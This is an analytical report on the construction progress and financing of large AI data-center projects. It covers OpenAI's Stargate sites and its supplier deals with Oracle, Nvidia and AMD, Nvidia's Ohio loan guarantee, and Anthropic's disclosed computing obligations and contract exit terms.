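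OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the capacity at other sites. Microsoft then joined Crusoe to develop the adjacent 900 MW. As at Mount Pleasant, Microsoft took over a location that became available when another company changed its plans. Crusoe's readiness to work with a new tenant probably made it cheap for OpenAI to leave. The 900 MW counts toward what gets built in Texas but not toward OpenAI's sites.

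Observers disagree about progress at the other two Texas sites. The satellite-analysis firm SynMax found that in early April 2026 builders in Shackelford County had cleared six plots and begun work on only one, according to a Financial Times investigation covered in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. In Milam County it saw one building under construction.

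OpenAI replied that its construction was on schedule and would speed up, citing rapid progress at the three Texas sites. Oracle said every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as delivery. Vantage had promised the first Shackelford building for late 2026, but Epoch AI notes that this is the date for handing the building to the tenant, who must still install and start the computers. The images showed that the whole 2 GW campus would not be ready in 2026, but OpenAI could still meet its schedule for one building while most of the campus was years away.

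Lordstown is the least advanced site. It is mainly a factory for AI servers and data-center equipment, run by SoftBank and Foxconn, and Epoch AI saw no large-scale data-center construction there. OpenAI had said that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI expects Milam County to finish at the end of 2028 and gives no date for Lordstown. Local opposition is another risk. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and some residents of Saline Township oppose the Michigan site.

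Electricity supply has affected the schedule at several sites. Connecting a gigawatt to the grid can take years, so at least three of the seven sites are to generate power from natural gas on site. The most suitable gas turbines were also scarce by 2025, and Vantage ordered more than 670 reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, to generate 2.58 GW in Shackelford County. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes that order as part of a scramble for equipment and argues that Stargate's sites are slower and more expensive than competitors'. Epoch AI thinks on-site gas probably saves time overall, at a higher cost; in New Mexico, however, it has caused delays.

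### How the New Mexico site fell behind

The New Mexico campus, known as Project Jupiter, consists of four large buildings on about 1,400 acres near Santa Teresa, close to the borders with Texas and Mexico. Its developers, Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion. Under the original public schedule, construction would start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. Construction began on time, but the developers still needed a permit for the power plant and a pipeline to fuel it.

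The air permit caused the first delay. The developers proposed two gas-fired power plants, East and West, and applied for a separate permit for each in November 2025. Under federal clean-air rules, a plant of this kind that can emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant counts as a major source and faces a much stricter review. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides for East and 249.97 tons for West. A single plant with the same total emissions would have almost doubled the threshold.

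State officials replied in December that East could actually emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The officials considered the requested limits too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and moved its target for a decision from April to July. The developers had also not secured all their turbines, and their application for West listed 34 turbines of two makes "depending on availability for purchase".

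On April 27 the developers withdrew both applications and proposed up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells made by Bloom Energy. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The new plan would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a tenth of the amount in the earlier request. Oracle (2026) wrote that it switched because fuel cells were better for the community and the environment. But Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that the turbines could not have cleared permitting in time, which gave Oracle a strong reason to switch anyway.

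The switch also required a new application and a new hearing, which the hearing officer first scheduled for mid-October. The developers' lawyers objected that this would leave the state too little time before its November 23 deadline. He then moved the hearing earlier, which angered the project's opponents, according to News From The States. Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported that by mid-October the proceeding had been delayed again. At the end of the month, neither the state's Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule officially on a timeline that Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic.

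Fuel cells did not solve the second problem, because they also run on natural gas. The gas was to come through a new pipeline called Green Chile, 17.77 miles long and 24 inches in diameter. In September 2025, a company that SemiAnalysis believes is an Oracle subsidiary signed an agreement with the pipeline firm Transwestern for gas to start flowing on August 15, 2026. Transwestern applied to federal regulators on January 29 under a fast-track procedure for smaller projects (Federal Register, 2026). That procedure works only if the applicant can resolve any protests quickly.

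On March 20 the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. In April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also filed a protest, because Transwestern's application lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern did not fix this within the 30 days allowed. On May 15 FERC opened a full review and asked for a study of routes that would avoid state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no workable alternative existed.

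The federal land agency moved much faster, approving the pipeline's path across about 16 miles of federal land in May after a 14-day environmental review, the trade journal P&GJ reported. Less than two miles of the route lay outside federal land, but the state's refusal was enough to block it. The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused again on July 15, writing that the project offered "no significant benefits for state lands" and would place an "extreme" burden on New Mexico's water and natural resources.

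On August 14, Transwestern moved the pipeline's start date to February 1, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). The new date still depends on approvals that New Mexico is contesting. In October, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). Cleanview puts the pipeline's cost at $60 million, about a thousandth of what Epoch AI expects the campus to cost.

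In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations when events outside its control interfere. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date, and was not trying to leave the project. A signed lease can therefore be weaker than it looks, because even when the tenant remains committed, the developer may have to carry the cost of a delay that neither of them caused. Blue Owl, the investment firm whose subsidiary is building the campus, said the notice did not change the financial commitments.

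Bloomberg reported in October that Oracle might also run the New Mexico site temporarily on compressed gas delivered by truck, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Oracle already does this at a data center near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. Trucks might be enough to start the first building, but replacing a pipeline designed to carry 400 million cubic feet a day would be difficult, and the fuel cells would still need an air permit.

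Forecasts for the site differ by as much as two years. In June Oracle told investors it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect no power there until 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in July, projects completion at the end of 2028. That is only a rough estimate, made by adding a year to a date in a stormwater permit. The SemiAnalysis forecast follows the permits and the pipeline much more closely, but it predates reports of trucked gas, which could bring some power sooner.

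On the day the force majeure notice became public, Oracle said that Project Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule". That could be true of the 2028 target, but it seems unlikely for the first half of 2027, because the pipeline will not open before February 2027 and the state had not granted the air permit by the end of October. OpenAI also said it was on schedule, but it named only the Texas sites.

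### Capacity running against capacity promised

In April 2026, about 6% of the capacity planned at the seven sites was running. The share has since risen because Abilene now has 824 MW of IT power. Adding 20% to 50% for cooling and other overheads brings that to roughly 1.0 to 1.2 GW of facility power. With nearly half of the four years gone, this is 10% to 12% of the 10 GW target, and all of it is at Abilene, where work began before the announcement.

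Large campuses take years to build, so a low share at the halfway point was predictable. Epoch AI expects five of the remaining six sites to finish in the last quarter of 2028, just before the four years end in January 2029. If they all do, Stargate will have more than 9 GW, and the Pike County campus could take OpenAI past 10 GW. But a delay of a few months at each site would leave most of the promised capacity unfinished at the deadline.

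None of this shows how much the partners have spent. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Abilene would have cost about $31 billion. That is far less than the $100 billion that OpenAI said it would begin deploying immediately, but it excludes spending on unfinished sites. In July, Epoch AI listed the New Mexico site's current cost as $0.0 billion because no computing was running there, although crews had been at work since October 2025. That figure will rise toward the projected $66.3 billion as buildings open, regardless of when the partners spend the money.

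The timing of chip purchases widens the gap. Tenants install servers and networking last, and these make up most of the cost, so a campus can look nearly finished in satellite images before most of the money is spent. However, the images don't show deposits on equipment.

Company accounts do not show how much has been spent on Stargate either. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment in the quarter it reported in September 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, but that figure covers its work for all customers. Developers also pay for many of the buildings and record that spending in their own accounts, and Oracle repays them through rent over many years.

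The spending and capacity targets also do not match. Spending $500 billion on 10 GW is $50 billion per gigawatt, above Epoch AI's figures of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At those prices, the partners could build all 10 GW for $120 billion to $200 billion less than they announced.

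## OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and Oracle: how share prices moved and how the terms changed

Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI reached agreements with three listed suppliers, Oracle and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, that ranged from a letter of intent to signed contracts. The suppliers' shares rose most after the signed deals, but Oracle's later lost all of their gain. Nvidia's planned investment and guarantee both shrank before they were signed.

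### Oracle's $300 billion contract

On September 9, 2025, Oracle reported that its remaining performance obligations had grown from $138 billion to $455 billion in three months. It also forecast that annual revenue from renting out computing would grow from $18 billion to $144 billion within four years. Its shares rose 36% the next day, their largest one-day gain since 1992, adding about $240 billion to its market value.

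The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. If Oracle's backlog included the whole contract, OpenAI accounted for about 95% of the increase. OpenAI would owe an average of $60 billion a year, but its annualized revenue in June was about $10 billion.

The rise in market value was also large for a contract of this size. Oracle has to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and interest out of the $300 billion in revenue. Even if it kept 30% as profit, it would earn only $90 billion, spread over years that had not yet started. Investors must also have been counting on renewals and other customers, or have believed the $144 billion forecast.

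By December 11, Oracle's shares had fallen about 40% from their close on the day of the jump and were well below their price before it. They dropped 11% that day alone, after Oracle reported higher spending on data centers and a backlog of $523 billion, 15% more than at the time of the jump. OpenAI had not canceled anything, but investors had become more worried about how much Oracle would have to borrow before OpenAI paid, and about whether OpenAI could pay at all. The size of the backlog doesn't help with the second worry, because it includes money owed by unprofitable and rich companies alike.

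### Nvidia's letter of intent and AMD's warrants

Nvidia's shares rose about 4% on September 22, 2025, when the company announced the letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The rise added about $170 billion to Nvidia's market value, although neither company was obliged to go ahead with the deal.

A customer's non-binding plan can encourage a supplier to take on binding commitments of its own. Nvidia must order chips, memory and other parts more than a year ahead, often under contracts it cannot cancel, according to Fortune's report on the risk warnings in Nvidia's November 2025 filing. If customers delay or change their plans, Nvidia may be left with stock it cannot sell. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia put its supply commitments at $279 billion, up from $119 billion three months earlier, though it can still change some of these before it places firm orders.

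The $100 billion investment never became a definitive agreement. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares as part of a larger funding round. The original plan would have released about $10 billion for each gigawatt that OpenAI deployed. The smaller purchase gave OpenAI money sooner but tied it less closely to construction.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics processors, had kept that tie in its own deal with OpenAI. On October 6, 2025, AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 GW of its chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. The first batch vests, or becomes usable, once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, and the rest as OpenAI's purchases grow to 6 GW. Vesting also requires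 AMD's share price to reach a series of targets, the last of them $600.

AMD's shares rose 24% that day, to about $204. At that price the full set of warrants would be worth about $33 billion, and at $600, $96 billion. OpenAI could sell the shares and spend the proceeds on chips, so the warrants work like a discount. AMD's existing shareholders pay for it, because their stakes shrink when OpenAI gets its shares. But they are well protected if the deal fails, because OpenAI gets no shares if it takes no chips. Wisconsin's tax credits for Foxconn limited the state's losses in the same way.

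### How money circulates between supplier and customer

Under the 2025 letter, Nvidia would have funded OpenAI's purchases of Nvidia chips. Its investment of about $10 billion per gigawatt would have covered 21% to 29% of the sales implied by Nvidia's estimates for the Ohio campus. OpenAI would have needed to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

Critics argue that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. Nvidia records the sale at once, but the customer might not have bought the chips without Nvidia's money. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would also lose both future sales and the value of its OpenAI shares. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent suffered similar losses around 2001, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes a concern that the problem could spread through the financial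 system, with a highly profitable chip company propping up customers that lose large amounts of money.

Nvidia's contracts with smaller cloud companies come closest to a closed loop. These companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity back from them if they cannot find enough other customers. In July 2026 these promises totaled $36 billion. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as outside customers use the capacity, so it pays the most when demand is weak.

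In its account of the Ohio deal, Nvidia defends its support for data centers as supply management, comparing securing sites with securing scarce memory and chip-making capacity. It argues that AI companies have plenty of customers, but that their credit histories have not kept up with their growth. It also argues that it could find another tenant for any site because its chips suit many kinds of work.

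Nvidia's other defense, that OpenAI will pay the rent, is true but incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *OpenAI joins PORTS-Pike project* that it would pay from revenue and "capital raised from investors", and Nvidia is one of those investors. Both companies also own shares in SB Energy, the landlord.

Still, little of the money spent on Nvidia's chips comes directly from Nvidia. At the average price Nvidia gives, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments of 12 GW would be worth about $450 billion to Nvidia. Nvidia's $30 billion investment would cover about 7% of that. The critics have a stronger case about shared risk. Nvidia's sales, investments and guarantees would all suffer if demand for AI computing fell, whether OpenAI pays with Nvidia's money or someone else's.

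### OpenAI's changing computing totals

OpenAI has given three different figures for what it plans to spend on computing. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote of about $1.4 trillion in commitments. In February 2026 the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion, and a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal showed about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

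| Date of statement | Total | Period | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | About eight years | Commitments for about 30 GW | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Computing | $120 billion, if it starts in 2026 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | $171 billion |

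In February OpenAI cut its plans by roughly a third on an annual basis. The total fell by more than half, but the new total covers about three fewer years than the earlier one. By July the annual average had almost returned to its late-2025 level.

The July plan may even be larger than the original one. If OpenAI had spread the $1.4 trillion evenly, it would have spent $875 billion in the first five years. Spending on data centers usually starts low and rises as more of them open, so the original plan probably implied less than that, and perhaps less than $856 billion.

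That comparison is rough because the totals may not cover the same things. The 30 GW in the 2025 figure almost certainly included the 10 GW in Nvidia's letter of intent, so it combined signed contracts with plans that were not yet contracts. Stan also warns that the July figure includes infrastructure as well as computing, which could explain part of the 43% increase since February. The February and July totals are easier to compare because they end in the same year, and the increase is large enough that OpenAI's plans probably grew.

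The amount OpenAI cannot cancel is a better measure of what it must pay. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an article on OpenAI's slowing growth, puts its non-cancelable computing purchases through 2030 at about $665 billion. If that is correct, OpenAI has already committed to more than its February target of $600 billion, and to about 78% of the July total. It could return to the February target only if suppliers agreed to release it from some of those purchases.

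Very little of this appears in OpenAI's own spending on buildings and equipment. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. Oracle, SB Energy and other suppliers borrow and build, and OpenAI pays them later. This keeps OpenAI's own debt and capital spending low, but the suppliers' lenders need OpenAI's revenue to arrive on time.

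OpenAI's plans depend on very fast growth. In the July presentation, it expected revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but still to spend $278 billion more than it took in over the five years. But by the end of November 2026, its annualized revenue had been flat at about $50 billion for two months, 20% below target, and it had lost $13.5 billion from operations in the latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

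Raising money had also become harder. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. It also reports pressure on Nvidia and Oracle as OpenAI's backers. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash during 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year. Lenders financing a building for 20 years have good reason to ask who besides OpenAI will pay for it, although two flat months do not show what OpenAI's revenue will be in 2030.

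### The Ohio campus: from $250 billion to $105 billion

Those lenders wanted a guarantor, as SB Energy's campus in Pike County, Ohio, shows. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so a loan backed only by its rent would have been expensive or impossible to get. On July 26, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion of financing for the whole site. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia was also considering a separate arrangement for about $350 billion of chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% on the morning of July 27.

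On August 14 the Journal reported that Nvidia had reduced the proposal to less than $120 billion, covering about half the site, to address investors' concerns about its exposure. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, goes further, arguing that the guarantee shrank because the share price fell. The timing fits, and nothing about the campus had changed in three weeks. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, also thought that Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and that the risk was making investors nervous (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). But lenders and SB Energy were still negotiating, and first proposals often shrink before signing.

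Three days later the companies signed the deal, with the guarantee capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW of the planned 8 GW. The July proposal would have had Nvidia back the whole site from the start, so it took on 42% of that amount for 53% of the capacity. If the two proposals covered the same kinds of payment, its exposure per gigawatt fell by only about a fifth. Most of the cut came from postponing any guarantee for the rest of the campus. Extending the guarantee to all 8 GW at the same rate would bring the total to about $198 billion, but Nvidia is not obliged to do that.

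The guarantee's cap is twice the estimated cost of the buildings it supports. In Epoch AI's cost model, everything except servers and networking costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $51 billion for 4.25 GW. The cap is probably higher because 20 years of rent also has to cover interest and because the guarantee includes some payments for power. According to Nvidia's filing, the guarantee covers the value of the buildings and "defined portions of lease and power payments", but not everything OpenAI owes.

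Under its 20-year lease, OpenAI will start paying for capacity only as SB Energy completes it. Development still depends on permits, environmental reviews, financing and infrastructure. SB Energy expects to have the first 800 MW ready in 2028, largely by using existing power lines. The other 90% of the campus needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction should continue until 2032.

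SB Energy will build the first 4.25 GW in nine phases, and Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the maximum it guarantees for each phase to fall over the 20 years as OpenAI pays its rent. So if OpenAI left, who lost money would depend on when it left and which buildings it gave up.

| If OpenAI leaves | What OpenAI owes | Who bears most of the remaining loss |
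|---|---|---|
| Before a building is ready | No rent on it, though possibly damages for breaking the lease | SB Energy and its lenders |
| After the lease on a guaranteed building begins | Rent, and repayment of anything Nvidia pays out | Nvidia, up to the limit for that phase |
| After the lease on a building outside the guarantee begins | Rent | SB Energy and its lenders, unless Nvidia has extended its support |

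In the second case, Nvidia would pay only what SB Energy failed to recover from a new tenant or a sale. SB Energy could not easily absorb a loss close to the $105 billion cap on its own. It was hoping to list its shares at a valuation of up to $50 billion, less than half the cap, according to reports cited in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

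In return for credit support that protects the landlord's rent, Nvidia secured a requirement that the campus use only its AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Over 20 years, OpenAI could refit the campus with several generations of chips. Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* points out that the exclusivity shuts AMD and Broadcom, another chip supplier, out of OpenAI's largest planned campus. OpenAI will therefore have to deploy elsewhere nearly all the AMD chips that count toward its warrants.

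It is less clear how much extra revenue Nvidia gains. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, it would have sold the Ohio chips to other customers, and the guarantee mainly secures a place to put them. If demand weakens, an exclusive site becomes much more valuable to Nvidia, but OpenAI also becomes more likely to default.

### Why the guarantee is more informative than the letter

Nvidia's $100 billion letter of 2025 and its $105 billion guarantee of 2026 involve the same customer and similar headline figures, but the guarantee is more specific. The letter showed that Nvidia hoped to sell 10 GW of equipment. Investors can work out from the guarantee which buildings Nvidia has backed, what would trigger a payment, when its exposure begins and the most it could lose. Nvidia must also report that maximum every quarter.

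Before the Ohio deal, Nvidia's disclosed guarantees on its partners' leases totaled $3.5 billion. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, had told clients that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was mostly limited to support for "a couple of smaller neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. That was a fair reading of what Nvidia had disclosed, according to The State of AI, but within six days the Ohio guarantee made it obsolete, raising the total about thirtyfold to $108.5 billion. Although a $100 billion partnership had been discussed publicly, investors had not known that Nvidia would take on a credit risk of this size.

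The terms also allow a rough estimate of Nvidia's likely loss, which the letter did not. Suppose OpenAI has a 25% chance of defaulting when the guarantee is at its maximum of $105 billion, and a new tenant would cover 60% of that amount. Nvidia would lose $42 billion in a default, so its expected loss would be $10.5 billion. If a wider slump meant that a new tenant would cover only 20%, the expected loss would double to $21 billion. Nvidia could manage either loss at its current rate of profit. It earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, so even the full $105 billion would take less than two quarters to earn. But it would probably earn less in a slump bad enough to bankrupt OpenAI.

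In October 2026 the shares of three of Nvidia's partners, the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell 15% to 20% in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% as lenders demanded a very high return for the risk (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). That same week, The Information counted $164.5 billion in commitments that Nvidia had made to support data centers, made up of $108.5 billion in guarantees and $56 billion for computing and buildings it has agreed to rent.

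The guaranteed total is the most Nvidia could have to pay, not a forecast of what it will pay. Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). By then the total had risen by another $9.5 billion to $118 billion (International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026)). In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the Ohio support applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported. The guarantee can therefore help OpenAI's landlord borrow, but it does not ensure that the campus will be built.

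### What the share-price moves can show

Shares rose much more after the signed deals than after Nvidia's letter of intent. This is partly because Nvidia was already worth more than $4 trillion, so a gain of $170 billion raised its share price by only about 4%.

| Date | News | What stood behind it | Share-price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | Oracle's $455 billion backlog | Signed contracts | Oracle up 36% |
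| September 22, 2025 | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Letter of intent | Nvidia up about 4% |
| October 6, 2025 | OpenAI to deploy 6 GW of AMD chips | Signed agreement, with warrants | AMD up 24% |
| July 27, 2026 | Nvidia may guarantee $250 billion | Reported talks | Nvidia down about 4.5% in the morning |

These are raw price changes, so they include any effect of movements in the wider market. In an event study, researchers estimate how a share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with the market, and subtract that from the actual change. If a share normally moves twice as much as the market and the market rises 1%, they would subtract 2 percentage points. That correction would barely affect Oracle's 36% or AMD's 24%, but it could account for much of a 4% move. Researchers would also have trouble separating the effect of OpenAI's contract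 on Oracle's shares from the effect of the revenue forecast that Oracle issued with its backlog. Four events at three companies are too few to establish a general pattern.

The July fall is still hard to explain by the guarantee alone. Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion at the time, judging by the price it had paid to buy back its own shares that quarter, so a 4.5% drop removed about $225 billion, nearly as much as the proposed $250 billion guarantee. For the guarantee alone to justify that drop, investors would have had to expect Nvidia to pay almost the full amount, with no new tenant and nothing recovered from the buildings. More likely, they also took the report as bad news about demand, since Nvidia's future sales to OpenAI would be less certain if OpenAI needed this much help to rent a building.

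## Anthropic's computing contracts: what the stock market filing shows is owed

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company preparing to sell shares must describe its debts and main contracts, and investors can sue if the final version is seriously wrong. Anthropic initially left several totals blank and supplied many of them in November amendments.

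In its November 10 amendment, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and the infrastructure behind it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. The payment schedule below assumes that this figure includes the first year's payments, as the wording suggests.

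| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

About half of the total is therefore due after 2030. The heaviest payments come between late 2027 and 2030.

Anthropic's obligations are mainly purchase commitments, such as contracts with cloud companies, and leases on chips and buildings. As of June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A company does not record such a lease as a debt on its balance sheet until it can use the chips or the building. Anthropic also had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, and took on about $245 billion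 of further minimum obligations after June. Some of the filing's figures overlap, so they cannot be added together.

Before November, journalists reported several lower totals, partly because they counted different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations, so its eventual spending could be well above $900.9 billion.

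### What Anthropic can and cannot cancel

Anthropic's firmest commitments include minimum-spend contracts with the cloud companies Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It owes them at least $276.2 billion in total, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by the end of the contract, for example, it would owe another $21.3 billion.

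Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits an "uncured material breach". This means a failure that deprives Anthropic of an important part of what it bargained for, and that Amazon does not fix in the time the contract allows. Anthropic probably could not cancel because an Amazon data center lost power for an afternoon. It probably could if Amazon failed for months to supply much of the promised capacity and did not fix the problem after a formal warning. A fall in demand for Anthropic's models would not give it the right to cancel.

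The Microsoft contract has the same exit, and it also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity, or tranche, that Microsoft has not delivered. If there were ten equal tranches and Microsoft missed two, Anthropic could cancel about $9 billion of the $44.9 billion minimum but would still owe about $36 billion. This right may prove useful, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

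Anthropic also leases chips through Broadcom. Those leases total about $161.2 billion, and neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults, according to a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus (KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*).

A further $213.8 billion is much less certain. Anthropic describes these arrangements as subject to "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The conditions include the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For instance, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. Nscale, another cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. AMD's agreement depends on pricing, financing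 and other terms.

The conditional and terminable arrangements made up 24% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported on November 2. Nearly all payments under them are due after September 2027, so the amount Anthropic owes for the coming year is much more certain than the amounts it owes for later years. If a supplier's financing fails, Anthropic owes less but also loses capacity it may badly need.

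The table compares earlier figures for five deals with the terms that Anthropic later disclosed.

| Supplier | Earlier figure | Later disclosure | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100 billion, announced | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Google | $111.1 billion, in the confidential draft | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Low use is no way out, because of the true-up |
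| Microsoft | $30 billion, announced | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or tranche by tranche for late capacity |
| SpaceX | Nearly $45 billion, in SpaceX's prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion plan, announced | Names Fluidstack as a developer and operator | No reported terms |

Anthropic now owes the three cloud companies more than the announcements and early drafts indicated. The Microsoft minimum is about 50% above the announced figure. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the Google minimum rose by nearly $7 billion in the week between the first public filing and its amendment.

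The $50 billion plan with Fluidstack, a data-center developer, is the hardest to match to a contract. Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, but that description doesn't show how much of the $50 billion Anthropic has signed for. Anthropic has spent very little of the money on assets it owns, since its spending on property and equipment of all kinds was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Under what it calls Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases chips to put in them. It commits to the buildings first and to most of the chips later. Much of the planned investment will therefore probably be rent.

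### The SpaceX contract and its 90-day exit

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns his AI business and rents computing to Anthropic. The companies announced their deal on May 6, 2026, saying that Anthropic would use more than 300 MW at a SpaceX data center in Memphis but giving no price, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Two weeks later, as it prepared its own stock market listing, SpaceX disclosed the terms of an expanded deal. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the full cost at nearly $45 billion.

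Thirty-six months at $1.25 billion a month comes to $45 billion. But a buyer that can leave on 90 days' notice has to pay for only about three more months, or $3.75 billion, which is 8% of the total.

The firm amount was higher at the start. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, according to the final SpaceX prospectus, neither company could give notice during the first three months. Anthropic was therefore initially committed for about six months, at a cost of up to $7.5 billion, or 17% of the total.

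The companies then changed the terms. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Its payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. There are now two agreements, and neither party can cancel the first until January 2027 or the second until March 2027. After those dates, either party can cancel with 90 days' notice.

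| Terms | Monthly payment | Headline total | Firm exposure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, after the first three months | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | $3.75 billion | 8% |
| Amended, at the start of December 2026 | $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | $12 billion to $19 billion | 10% to 15% |
| Amended, once notice is possible on both agreements | $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | $9.3 billion | 8% |

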